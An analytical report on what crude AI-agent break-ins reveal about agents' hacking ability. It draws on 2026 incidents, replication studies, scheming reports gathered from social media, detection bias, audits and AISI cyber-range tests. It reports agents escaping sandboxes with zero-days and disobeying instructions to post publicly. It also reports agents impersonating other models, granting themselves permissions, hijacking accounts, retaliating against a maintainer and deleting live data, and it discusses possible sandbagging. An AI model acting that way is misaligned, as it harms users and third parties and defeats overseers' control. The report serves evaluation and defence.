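Zero-days appear only in the row where the agents first had to break out of a closed environment. We would expect this if agents choose the attack that takes the least effort. But half of the pattern, the use of advanced attacks against strong barriers, would appear whatever the agents preferred, because only advanced attacks get through such barriers and the table includes only agents that got through.

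The informative cases are those in which agents did something simple when they could have done something advanced. Controlled tests of the same models are better evidence of whether they could have done more than the break-ins are.

Even then, too much else varied to attribute the whole difference to the defences. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its evaluation also prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", whereas Anthropic's exercises prescribed no particular method. OpenAI's agents may have used advanced methods partly because they had been told to.

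The agents also had different beliefs about their surroundings. Anthropic had told the Claude models that nothing around them was real, which might make a noisy, simple attack seem harmless. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. AISI could not establish when, or how far, Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

The incidents also differed in how many agents were involved and how long they had. Each of Anthropic's incidents came from separate runs, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents pooled their work over several days. If Anthropic had let 1,200 copies of Mythos 5 share a message board, they might have found zero-days too, even with a weak password within reach. A single OpenAI agent with only a few hours might never have got past Artifactory, and its log would then have contained little more than a failed request for a file.

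## When crude behaviour does reflect a limit or a mistake

An agent that deletes the wrong database has usually made a mistake, and an agent that keeps failing at an attack may just be bad at attacking. Anyone who suspects hidden skill behind every crude incident will often be wrong. They will also be hard to refute, because they can say the agent was saving effort when it succeeds crudely and wasn't trying when it fails.

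### Mistakes in everyday work

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the causes blamed for agent incidents produce the harm, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the blamed cause. If agents do the harm in the rebuilt incident but not in the control, the blamed cause is probably the right one. Ordinary code checks the files and databases at the end to determine whether harm occurred.

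In one of the incidents, from July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug, and the project's tests use the live database, so running them to check the fix wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped them in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and no live records disappeared in any of the 15 sessions.

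ROGUE-AI built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% of control runs. ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure overstates how many of these mistakes current models still make. The five models caused the harm in 57 replications (53%) in the main runs. Another 23 reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models, and 16 did so only in later rounds, mostly after changes such as giving the agent more turns.

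Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

These agents often had the skill to avoid the harm but didn't recognize that they needed to. When the researchers added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The other four models improved less, causing harm in up to 62% of sessions. A neutral note of the same length left the rate between 83% and 98%. The researchers also had an AI model read 164 harmful sessions. It found none in which the agent named the hazard before acting, although in 64 the agent had already seen evidence of it.

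A mistake doesn't explain every case. The researchers reran 208 harmful sessions from the harmful step with the same model, changing one thing each time. In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the step even when a warning appeared immediately before it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these. Those models may not have understood the warning, or may have understood it and carried on.

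We can infer very little about how well an agent could break into a database from seeing it delete one. We can't even infer much about the model, since differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%.

The results apply better to everyday work than to the 2026 break-ins. Wang and colleagues use "goal overreach" for cases in which an agent exceeded its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox. Goal overreach was the main cause in 21 of 30 incidents from developers' own evaluations, but in only 1 of 67 incidents involving coding agents. AI models assigned these labels, though one of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 and agreed with all of them.

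The team also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents with impossible tasks began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of their older or weaker models, and withheld a necessary key from half of them. Of the 35 agents without the key, 11 posted requests on the board. When the configuration listed a read-only server in place of the board, none of the 70 agents posted.

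No agent obtained its key this way, and the experiment left out the escape from the sandbox. But a fairly weak model took the same first step as agents that later found zero-days, so an observer who saw only that step could not have told them apart.

### A limit that lasted a few months

Some agents behaved crudely because they could do no better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, agents could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. When an agent from that period gave up after a few basic attempts, limited ability was a good explanation.

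The finding soon went out of date. In April, according to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, so agents could still be called unreliable. By December that was no longer true either, as two newer models had broken into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run.

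The February finding may still have been right about the models of its time. The same publication noted that the length of task agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about 2.7 times its February level by December. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (*AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

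A known limit can explain a crude attack only if it applied to the model that carried out the attack. Everyday mistakes also change between models. On 63 of the ROGUE-AI replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. The comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so it doesn't cover the full range of incidents.

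### Poor security or rogue agents

Many security experts blame the 2026 incidents on the people who ran the tests. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security firm Acalvio, told Axios that when safety testing depends on the test environment staying secure, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Robert Costello of Merlin Group said that leading AI companies should set the standard for systems that allow for human error. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues.

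This account is largely right about how the agents got the opportunity. Better-configured networks would have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins, whatever the models were like. It also shows that an agent can attack a real company without having rebelled, since these agents were mostly trying to complete the tests they had been given.

But if the companies' security was weak, the break-ins aren't evidence that the models couldn't have got past stronger security, so they shouldn't reassure us about the models' abilities.

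The explanation also works less well for OpenAI's escape. Avoidable mistakes made it easier, but the agents still needed zero-days.

Bad configuration also doesn't explain what agents did once they had access. Techdirt reports that OpenAI's agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board and created an account whose name looked like an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The trick is old and requires little skill, but it is hard to attribute to a badly configured sandbox.

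### Do careless systems give warning of careful ones?

Crude incidents might be good news if the first AI systems to attack are the careless ones. The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) makes this argument about systems that want to take over the world. It is named after a video-game character who charges into battle before his team is ready and gets everyone killed.

In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AI systems secretly plan an attack, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most likely after about 3.8 years, when it is far from ready. With only 10 systems, the first attack most likely comes after about 7.5 years.

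In another version, developers release better systems over five years, and the preparation time they need falls from 10 years to 1. In the median simulation, the first attack comes after 1.7 years. The attacker is typically an early system that attacks 7.6 years too soon, so people learn of the danger before the more capable systems are ready.

Titotal presents these models as illustrations and calls the whole subject speculative. The results depend heavily on the systems making separate errors, but copies of the same AI would probably share many errors. If half of the variance in the estimates were common to all 1,000 systems, the first attack would come about two years later on average. Careful systems could attack first if AI improved quickly and the early systems' errors were small, though titotal thinks this is unlikely.

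Even if the argument is right, an early failure is weak evidence about the skill of the systems that are still waiting, because the first attacker in the model is the one that most underestimated the task. It is better evidence about their willingness to attack. If developers trained them in much the same way, some may be just as willing, and titotal expects more failed attacks if malevolent systems are more common.

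People also have to notice a warning and act on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, expresses doubt that anyone can predict warning shots and argues that humanity isn't prepared to make full use of them. Titotal concedes that a weak first attack could make people feel falsely secure, but expects a series of stronger ones to alert them.

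In 2026, a crude break-in came before the far more sophisticated attack on Hugging Face, but it did not serve as a warning because Anthropic discovered it only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

### Can anything refute a claim of hidden skill?

Researchers have read too much into impressive stories before. In the 1970s, many believed that apes could learn human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

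Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In one study, researchers looking for cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though a model that simply played badly would also make unexpected moves.

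Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating a more mundane explanation in advance and including a control condition that could confirm it. They also advise against attributing behaviour to complex thought when something simpler would explain it. Someone goes against both recommendations if they infer from a single crude break-in that the agent was a skilled hacker saving effort.

Some researchers argue that anecdotes are not good enough, even when the worst case is what matters. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have made one mistake, and only a repeated pattern can settle which.

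The tennis example applies well to propensity but less well to capability. One wrong call can't show that a player tends to cheat, but one very fast serve shows that the player can serve that fast. Likewise, a single well-documented break-in gives a lower bound on what an agent can do. The documentation matters because a person could have done part of the work, as may have happened in the TaskRabbit story.

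The objection that claims of hidden skill can't be disproved is stronger. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent is highly capable. The observer explains crude success as saving effort, failure as not trying, and failure on a demanding test as sandbagging. If the observer treats each of these results as just as likely from a capable agent as from a weak one, they can never lower the estimate below 30%.

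But by the same reasoning, none of those results could raise it above 30% either. An observer who makes excuses for every failure has no reason to worry more as crude incidents accumulate, and the estimate depends entirely on whatever evidence supported it at the start.

The objection doesn't affect the claim that a crude success doesn't show the upper limit of an agent's abilities, because that claim doesn't attribute hidden skill to the agent. Anyone who claims that a particular agent can do much more needs separate evidence, such as a test in which it did. They should also say in advance which results would change their mind.

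### Signs of a real limit

Repeating a failed attempt unchanged suggests a limit or a mistake, because a capable agent has a reason to change its approach when a method fails. Trying 50 different passwords is a crude but sensible search, but saving effort can't explain running the same command 50 times and getting the same error. Repetition is stronger evidence if the agent had only one target and plenty of time, though the cause may be the software around the model rather than the model.

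Weak results under full elicitation are more convincing, because the evaluator has tried to remove the other explanations. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network even though its cyber safeguards were off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Each result is much better evidence of a limit than a long list of guessed passwords, though only for targets like those tested.

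Errors on harmless tasks are also useful evidence, because an agent has little motive to hide its ability when tidying a user's files. In one ROGUE-AI replication, some files were only placeholders for contents stored online. The agent copied the empty placeholders and then deleted the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did this in all three sessions, even when running in their developers' own coding products.

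Such an error is evidence only about tasks that need the same skill. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so trouble with placeholders doesn't make a model harmless. But if the same model broke into a company and took a folder of empty files, an observer would have good reason to think it had meant to take the real files and mistook the empty ones for them.

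## Which misbehaviour gets noticed

People notice when an agent wipes a database, because somebody soon needs the data, but they may never notice an agent that gets in through an unknown flaw and copies the data without changing anything. So even if agents used crude and sophisticated methods equally often, most recorded incidents could be crude.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cause 100 incidents. Half are crude. The other half are subtle, meaning the agent used a sophisticated method and left few visible signs. If people notice 80% of the crude incidents and 5% of the subtle ones, they notice 40 crude incidents and, on average, 2.5 subtle ones, so about 94% of the incidents they notice are crude.

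To infer what happened from what people noticed, an observer has to know how often people notice each kind of incident. The table below again assumes 40 crude and 2.5 subtle incidents, with people noticing 80% of the crude ones, and varies the percentage of subtle ones they notice.

| Share of subtle incidents that people notice | Subtle incidents that happened | Crude share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
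| 80% | about 3 | 94% |
| 40% | about 6 | 89% |
| 5% | 50 | 50% |
| 1% | 250 | 17% |

Nothing in the 42.5 noticed incidents reveals which row is right.

Detection bias can distort trends in reported misbehaviour. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents a year, of which 80 are crude in the first year and only 20 in the second, while the rest are skilled. If people notice 80% of crude incidents and 5% of skilled ones, they notice 65 incidents in the first year and 20 in the second. Reports fall by more than two thirds, although the agents misbehave just as often and with more skill.

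This argument assumes that crude incidents are easier to notice, which the break-ins of 2026 only partly support. Hugging Face noticed a very sophisticated attack within two days, while Anthropic's crude break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months. The attack on Hugging Face was hard to miss because it involved hundreds of agents. The bias depends on how visible a method is, which sophistication only partly determines.

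### What users post on X

Developers hold the logs of everyday use, so outsiders mostly learn about misbehaviour when a user complains. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wanted evidence of scheming from outside the laboratory, and in *Scheming in the wild* they collected such complaints from the social network X. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. This includes an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

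The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 such posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these posts, including any screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence was. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that was better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and they described 698 separate incidents.

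The scoring seems about as reliable as a person's. On 52 test posts, the model's agreement with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. But 516 of the 698 incidents only just qualified, with a score of 5, and none scored 9.

In the only incident to score 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The maintainer was almost certain to notice, and he wrote about the incident himself.

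Many of the other methods were simple too. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account. Another, running on Google's Gemini, edited a settings file to give itself permission to change other files. However, the score does not measure sophistication, so the study does not report what share of incidents were crude.

Users can post only about behaviour they can see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that somebody must also notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters, be free to share it and want to post it on X. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but that nobody can determine how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

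Several cases of deception became public only when the deception failed. An agent running on the model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours and then confessed. Gemini made up an innocent explanation for how it knew something about a user, but the user could read its plan to do so in its reasoning. If the agent had kept up the pretence and Gemini's reasoning had been hidden, neither user would have had anything to post.

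The selection rules probably removed more subtle cases than crude ones. The researchers told the model to treat anything doubtful as an ordinary error. This was a sensible precaution against false alarms, but subtle misbehaviour is more likely to be doubtful. They also found no clear cases of a model giving a false account of its own reasoning, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside experiments. They found no sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) either, which they attribute to sandbagging being specific to tests. Even if a model did sandbag in everyday use, a user who got a poor answer would rarely know that the model could have done better.

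### More reports, mostly minor harm

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3. A general increase in complaints therefore can't explain the whole rise. But developers released several new agents during those months, and the researchers had no data on how much people used them. If people used agents five times as much, incidents would rise about fivefold without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave.

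Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents. Most of the harm was minor, limited or easy to reverse, but a few cases were more serious. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the entire infrastructure of a live service, including 2.5 years of student submissions. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive when asked to clear a cache. The researchers say the more severe cases are hard to attribute to scheming, because a misunderstood instruction could explain them as well or better.

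They also warn against assuming this level of harm will stay the same, since it depends on what people entrust to agents. The harm in posted cases is a poor guide to the harm in unnoticed ones, because people notice a missing drive whatever the cause but may not notice that someone has stolen a copy of its contents.

The centre has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government backing. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's total, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. Most still caused no significant harm, but the observatory rated a growing share as more severe because of the deception or misalignment involved. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* gives the same July figure, but it is an AI-generated summary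 of news coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These later figures don't continue the steep rise of the winter. The observatory counted 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, so if it kept the same method, the count must have fallen by June before recovering in July. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye, so the swings may reflect what developers were using and discussing as much as how agents behaved.

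Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, incident counts will increasingly understate the problem.

### How long zero-day attacks stayed hidden

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long sophisticated attacks by humans can go unnoticed. In *Before We Knew It*, they looked for past zero-day attacks in records kept by the security company Symantec, where they both worked. The records covered programs that people downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious programs that nobody recognised as such at the time.

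When a software flaw becomes public, antivirus companies learn to recognise files that exploit it. Bilge and Dumitras took the files Symantec had learned to recognise this way and looked them up in old records of files on people's computers. If one had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

The researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way between 2008 and 2011. The attacks ran for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public, with a median of about 8 months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. For 11 of the 18, nobody had previously known of any zero-day attack. Some attacks may have started before the records did, so the researchers treat the durations as lower bounds. However, a malicious file on a computer shows only that an attack was attempted, not that it succeeded.

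For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers while the flaw was still secret. Once a flaw was public, the number of recorded attacks on it rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Anyone who only counted attacks would have concluded that attackers almost always use known flaws, even though somebody had exploited these flaws for months before they became public. Part of the increase may come from the researchers' method, since they counted downloads before the disclosure and antivirus detections after it.

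The parallel with AI agents is imperfect. Much antivirus software can barely detect new exploits, but an agent usually leaves a log of its commands, and a developer who reads the log may recognise an attack even if the flaw it exploits is new. Somebody still has to read the log, though, and OpenAI's experience with the message board showed that they also have to understand what it means.

### Crude on purpose

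Attackers can also have a reason to look crude. Many fraudulent emails promise a fortune from Nigeria, a story so well known that most people recognise the fraud at once. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that being so easy to recognise can help the scammer.

Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer may then have to write to each respondent for weeks before any money arrives. When someone replies and then backs out, the scammer has wasted effort on a false positive, a person mistaken for a victim. A believable email attracts many such people. An absurd one puts them off at the start, so those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

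In an example with invented figures, each reply costs a scammer $50 of work, and each victim pays $2,000. The scammer can send a believable email or an absurd one to the same million people.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 6 |
| Income | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost of answering | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | $30,000 loss | $7,000 profit |

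The absurd email loses four victims but saves $45,000 of work. Answering replies is worthwhile only if the share of repliers who pay exceeds the cost of answering one reply divided by the income from one victim. Here that threshold is $50/$2,000, or 2.5%. Only 1% of the people who answer the believable email pay, compared with 6% for the absurd one.

So a scammer who sends a clumsy email may be able to write a much better one. Herley's argument shows why clumsy emails can be profitable, but not that scammers choose clumsiness for that reason. They may just copy emails that worked for somebody else.

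The argument also holds only if replies are expensive to answer. If an AI system could answer each one for $1, a scammer would earn $19,000 from the believable email and $11,900 from the absurd one. Scammers who used such a system would no longer have a reason to look crude, so they should send more convincing emails.

An AI agent rarely needs to filter out sceptical people, but it might have another reason to look less able than it is. For example, it might expect that showing its skill would lead to tighter restrictions. Researchers have not shown that an agent chose a crude method to influence how people judged it, rather than only to save effort.

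### Estimating the missing share

Subtle incidents could be missing from the record because of detection bias, but this does not show that any have occurred. The record would contain no subtle incidents if agents had never misbehaved subtly, and it would often contain none even if they had done so a few times.

If the detection rate is known, an empty record can still be evidence about how many subtle incidents occurred. Suppose each incident has an independent 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that all of them go unnoticed is then 60% if there are 10 and only 8% if there are 50, so an empty record would be fairly good evidence that there were not 50. But if the chance of noticing each one is only 1%, all 50 would go unnoticed about 60% of the time. Anyone who argues that there are many hidden incidents, or none, therefore needs an estimate of the detection rate.

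Retrospective searches can provide an estimate of the total number of zero-days. Of the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found, 7 (39%) were already known to be zero-days. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports that Symantec's analysts had identified 43 zero-days over the same four years. If those 43 were also about 39% of the total, there were roughly 110 altogether. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

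The estimate is rough because it rests on only 18 flaws. The share that people already knew could be anywhere from 17% to 64%, which puts the total between about 70 and 250. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, but the search missed many attacks that came through websites or through files that changed with every copy, and the analysts had caught a number of those. Two lists that cover different kinds of attack overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too high. The search also could not find flaws that never became public, which makes the total too low. Bilge and Dumitras say only that there may have been more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

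Developers who have kept their logs can search them in the same way when they learn about a new kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic did this after OpenAI's disclosure. But people search for what they already know to look for, so a new kind of subtle misbehaviour may escape a retrospective search too.

A random audit can find some of the misbehaviour that nobody reported, because the auditors choose logs by chance, whether or not anything looked suspicious. Suppose a developer has logs of a million runs, and users and staff have reported 200 incidents. Auditors read 10,000 logs chosen at random and find 10 incidents, of which people had reported 2. At that rate, the million runs would contain about 1,000 incidents, of which people reported about 20%. With only 10 incidents in the sample, the true total could plausibly be between about 500 and 1,800.

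The auditors can also compare how often crude and subtle incidents are reported. If 4 of the 10 incidents they found were crude and 6 were subtle, and both of the reported ones were crude, then perhaps half of the crude incidents were reported and few or none of the subtle ones. This gives estimates of the two rates that were invented for the example at the start of this section, although 10 incidents are far too few to measure them well.

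Audits are weakest for rare events. If the auditors found nothing in 10,000 logs, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 contained an incident they would recognise. At that rate, a million runs could still include up to about 300 with such an incident.

Auditors will miss some subtle incidents too. The developer can measure this by adding logs from staged incidents to the sample without telling the auditors which logs are staged. If the auditors recognise 5 of 20 staged subtle incidents, they probably miss about three quarters of the real ones, so finding 6 real ones would suggest the sample contains about 24. This correction works only if the staged incidents are about as hard to recognise as the real ones, and the staff who design them can imitate only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

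## How evaluators should estimate the threat

A perfect audit would show a developer how often its agents misbehave and by what methods, but not the most they can do. A single incident can bear on several questions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research organisation, describes one in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). An internal OpenAI model had explicit instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post a proposed change publicly on GitHub.

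An evaluator can draw conclusions about the model's capability ceiling (it was able to find such a flaw), its propensity (it would disobey a clear instruction) and its exposure (its sandbox had a way out). Exposure here means everything the agent can reach, including computers, credentials and people.

### Three separate estimates

Different evidence bears on each estimate:

| Evidence | Capability ceiling | Propensity | Exposure |
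|---|---|---|---|
| A crude break-in | A low lower bound | Some, if the number of opportunities is known | One open route |
| An advanced break-in | A higher lower bound | The same | One open route |
| A test in which the agent has orders to attack | The main evidence | None | None |
| Ordinary tasks with a chance to break the rules | Little | The main evidence | None |
| A check of network connections, permissions and passwords | None | None | The main evidence |

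How likely a model is to misbehave and how capable it is can change in opposite directions, and a single threat score would hide both changes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, in evaluations that included a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks. But Astra is also a much better hacker, with an average success rate of 59% on one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 27% for Sol.

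A model that attacks less often can do more damage if more of its attacks succeed. The expected number of break-ins is the number of opportunities, times the chance of attacking at each one, times the share of attacks that succeed. As an invented example, suppose two agents each have 10,000 opportunities. The older one attacks 10 times with a 20% success rate, so we would expect 2 break-ins. The newer one attacks 4 times with an 80% success rate, so we would expect 3.2.

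Refusal rates are good evidence about malicious use, but they don't measure a model's propensity to misbehave on its own. OpenAI reports that in tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and Sol refuses 59%. An agent that refuses a criminal's request may still break into a database to finish its own task.

Exposure is the easiest of the three to measure, yet the people running tests have repeatedly got it wrong, as in the misconfigured tests at Irregular. The safest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, because a configuration document may describe only the intended setup. IST notes that in all the incidents it examined, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

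Exposure is also the easiest to change. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access that the institute introduced before resuming most of its testing. In the new environment, the same models would be just as skilled and perhaps just as willing to break the rules, but they could reach less.

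### Why elicitation should set the ceiling

When an agent fails a task, it may have lacked the skill, but it may also have refused, misunderstood the goal or run out of time. Elicitation removes the other explanations one at a time. Evaluators state the goal plainly, supply suitable tools and switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse. They give the model a large token budget, and they run the test repeatedly because it may succeed only occasionally. They also check the transcripts for failures that a broken tool or a confusing prompt could have caused. If the model still fails, lack of skill is the most likely explanation.

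Nobody removes these obstacles in a real incident. The earliest of Anthropic's crude break-ins dates from April 2026, the same month AISI tested another of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. An evaluator would have learned far more about what Anthropic's models could do from that test than from a log of guessed passwords. Evaluators should still raise their estimate after an incident if the agent used a more advanced method than it had managed in any test.

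Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat from AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and that only strong detection can provide one. They are right that it takes strong detection to learn how often such attacks happen and whom they hit. But even perfect detection would record only what agents did against the defences they met, so evaluators still need elicitation to measure what agents could do.

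Elicitation takes time and money, and evaluators are short of both. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time to study models before release, while the cost of computing soared. Rushed evaluations tend to underestimate the most a model can do. Evaluators should publish the token budget and the number of attempts along with the result, so that readers can judge how hard they tried.

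### The AI Security Institute's network tests

AISI's tests on simulated company networks are among the best public evidence of what agents can do when they try. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

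AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems to which it already had network access. Nobody was defending the test network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

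The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. That caution was justified, since a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed The Last Ones 6 times, up from 3, but this is weaker evidence of progress because chance could easily explain the difference with ten attempts each.

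In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weak entry point planted by the designers. The models started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' administrator.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

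The conditions matter a good deal for what follows from these results:

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | The publicly available models would refuse some of this work |
| Automated protection, but no security staff watching or responding | The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | They started with more access than AISI intended |
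| Some Windows protections were off, and the latest security updates were missing | The network was easier to attack than a fully protected one |
| No cloud systems or real users | The models had fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| No internet access and no human help | A real attacker could have had both |

The router error is probably the most serious of these problems, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that in the next version, AISI will run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network. Until then, the result is much better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one.

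With 12 successes in 12 runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed in more than about 78% of attempts on this network under these conditions. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so Sol's failures don't establish the limit of its abilities.

Harder tasks can help evaluators find the upper limit of a model's ability. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. It solved none of the Elite ones, so its limit on this benchmark seems to lie between Hard and Elite. But Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, as did Sol (17% on Hard and 15% on Medium), so Irregular's difficulty ratings evidently don't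 quite match how difficult the challenges are for these models.

The costs also help evaluators estimate how readily an attacker would escalate. If an advanced attack on a network like this costs about $168 in computing, an attacker saves at most that much by guessing a password instead. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars would have little reason to give up because the password is strong. But an agent that is allowed only 2 million tokens can't run an attack that takes 73 million, however skilled the model is.

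### A procedure for a crude incident

When an agent has broken in by crude means, investigators can get much more out of the case than its log contains. They should:

1. Identify the cheapest method that was open to the agent. This gives the required sophistication, and so the lower bound that the success supports.
2. Check what else the agent tried, in what order, and what it had read about the defences.
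3. Rerun the case in a sealed copy of the environment with that method closed, and watch whether the agent stops, repeats itself or escalates.
4. Compare the result with what the same model can do under elicitation, taking into account any difference in tools and budget.
5. Update the estimates of ceiling, propensity and exposure separately.

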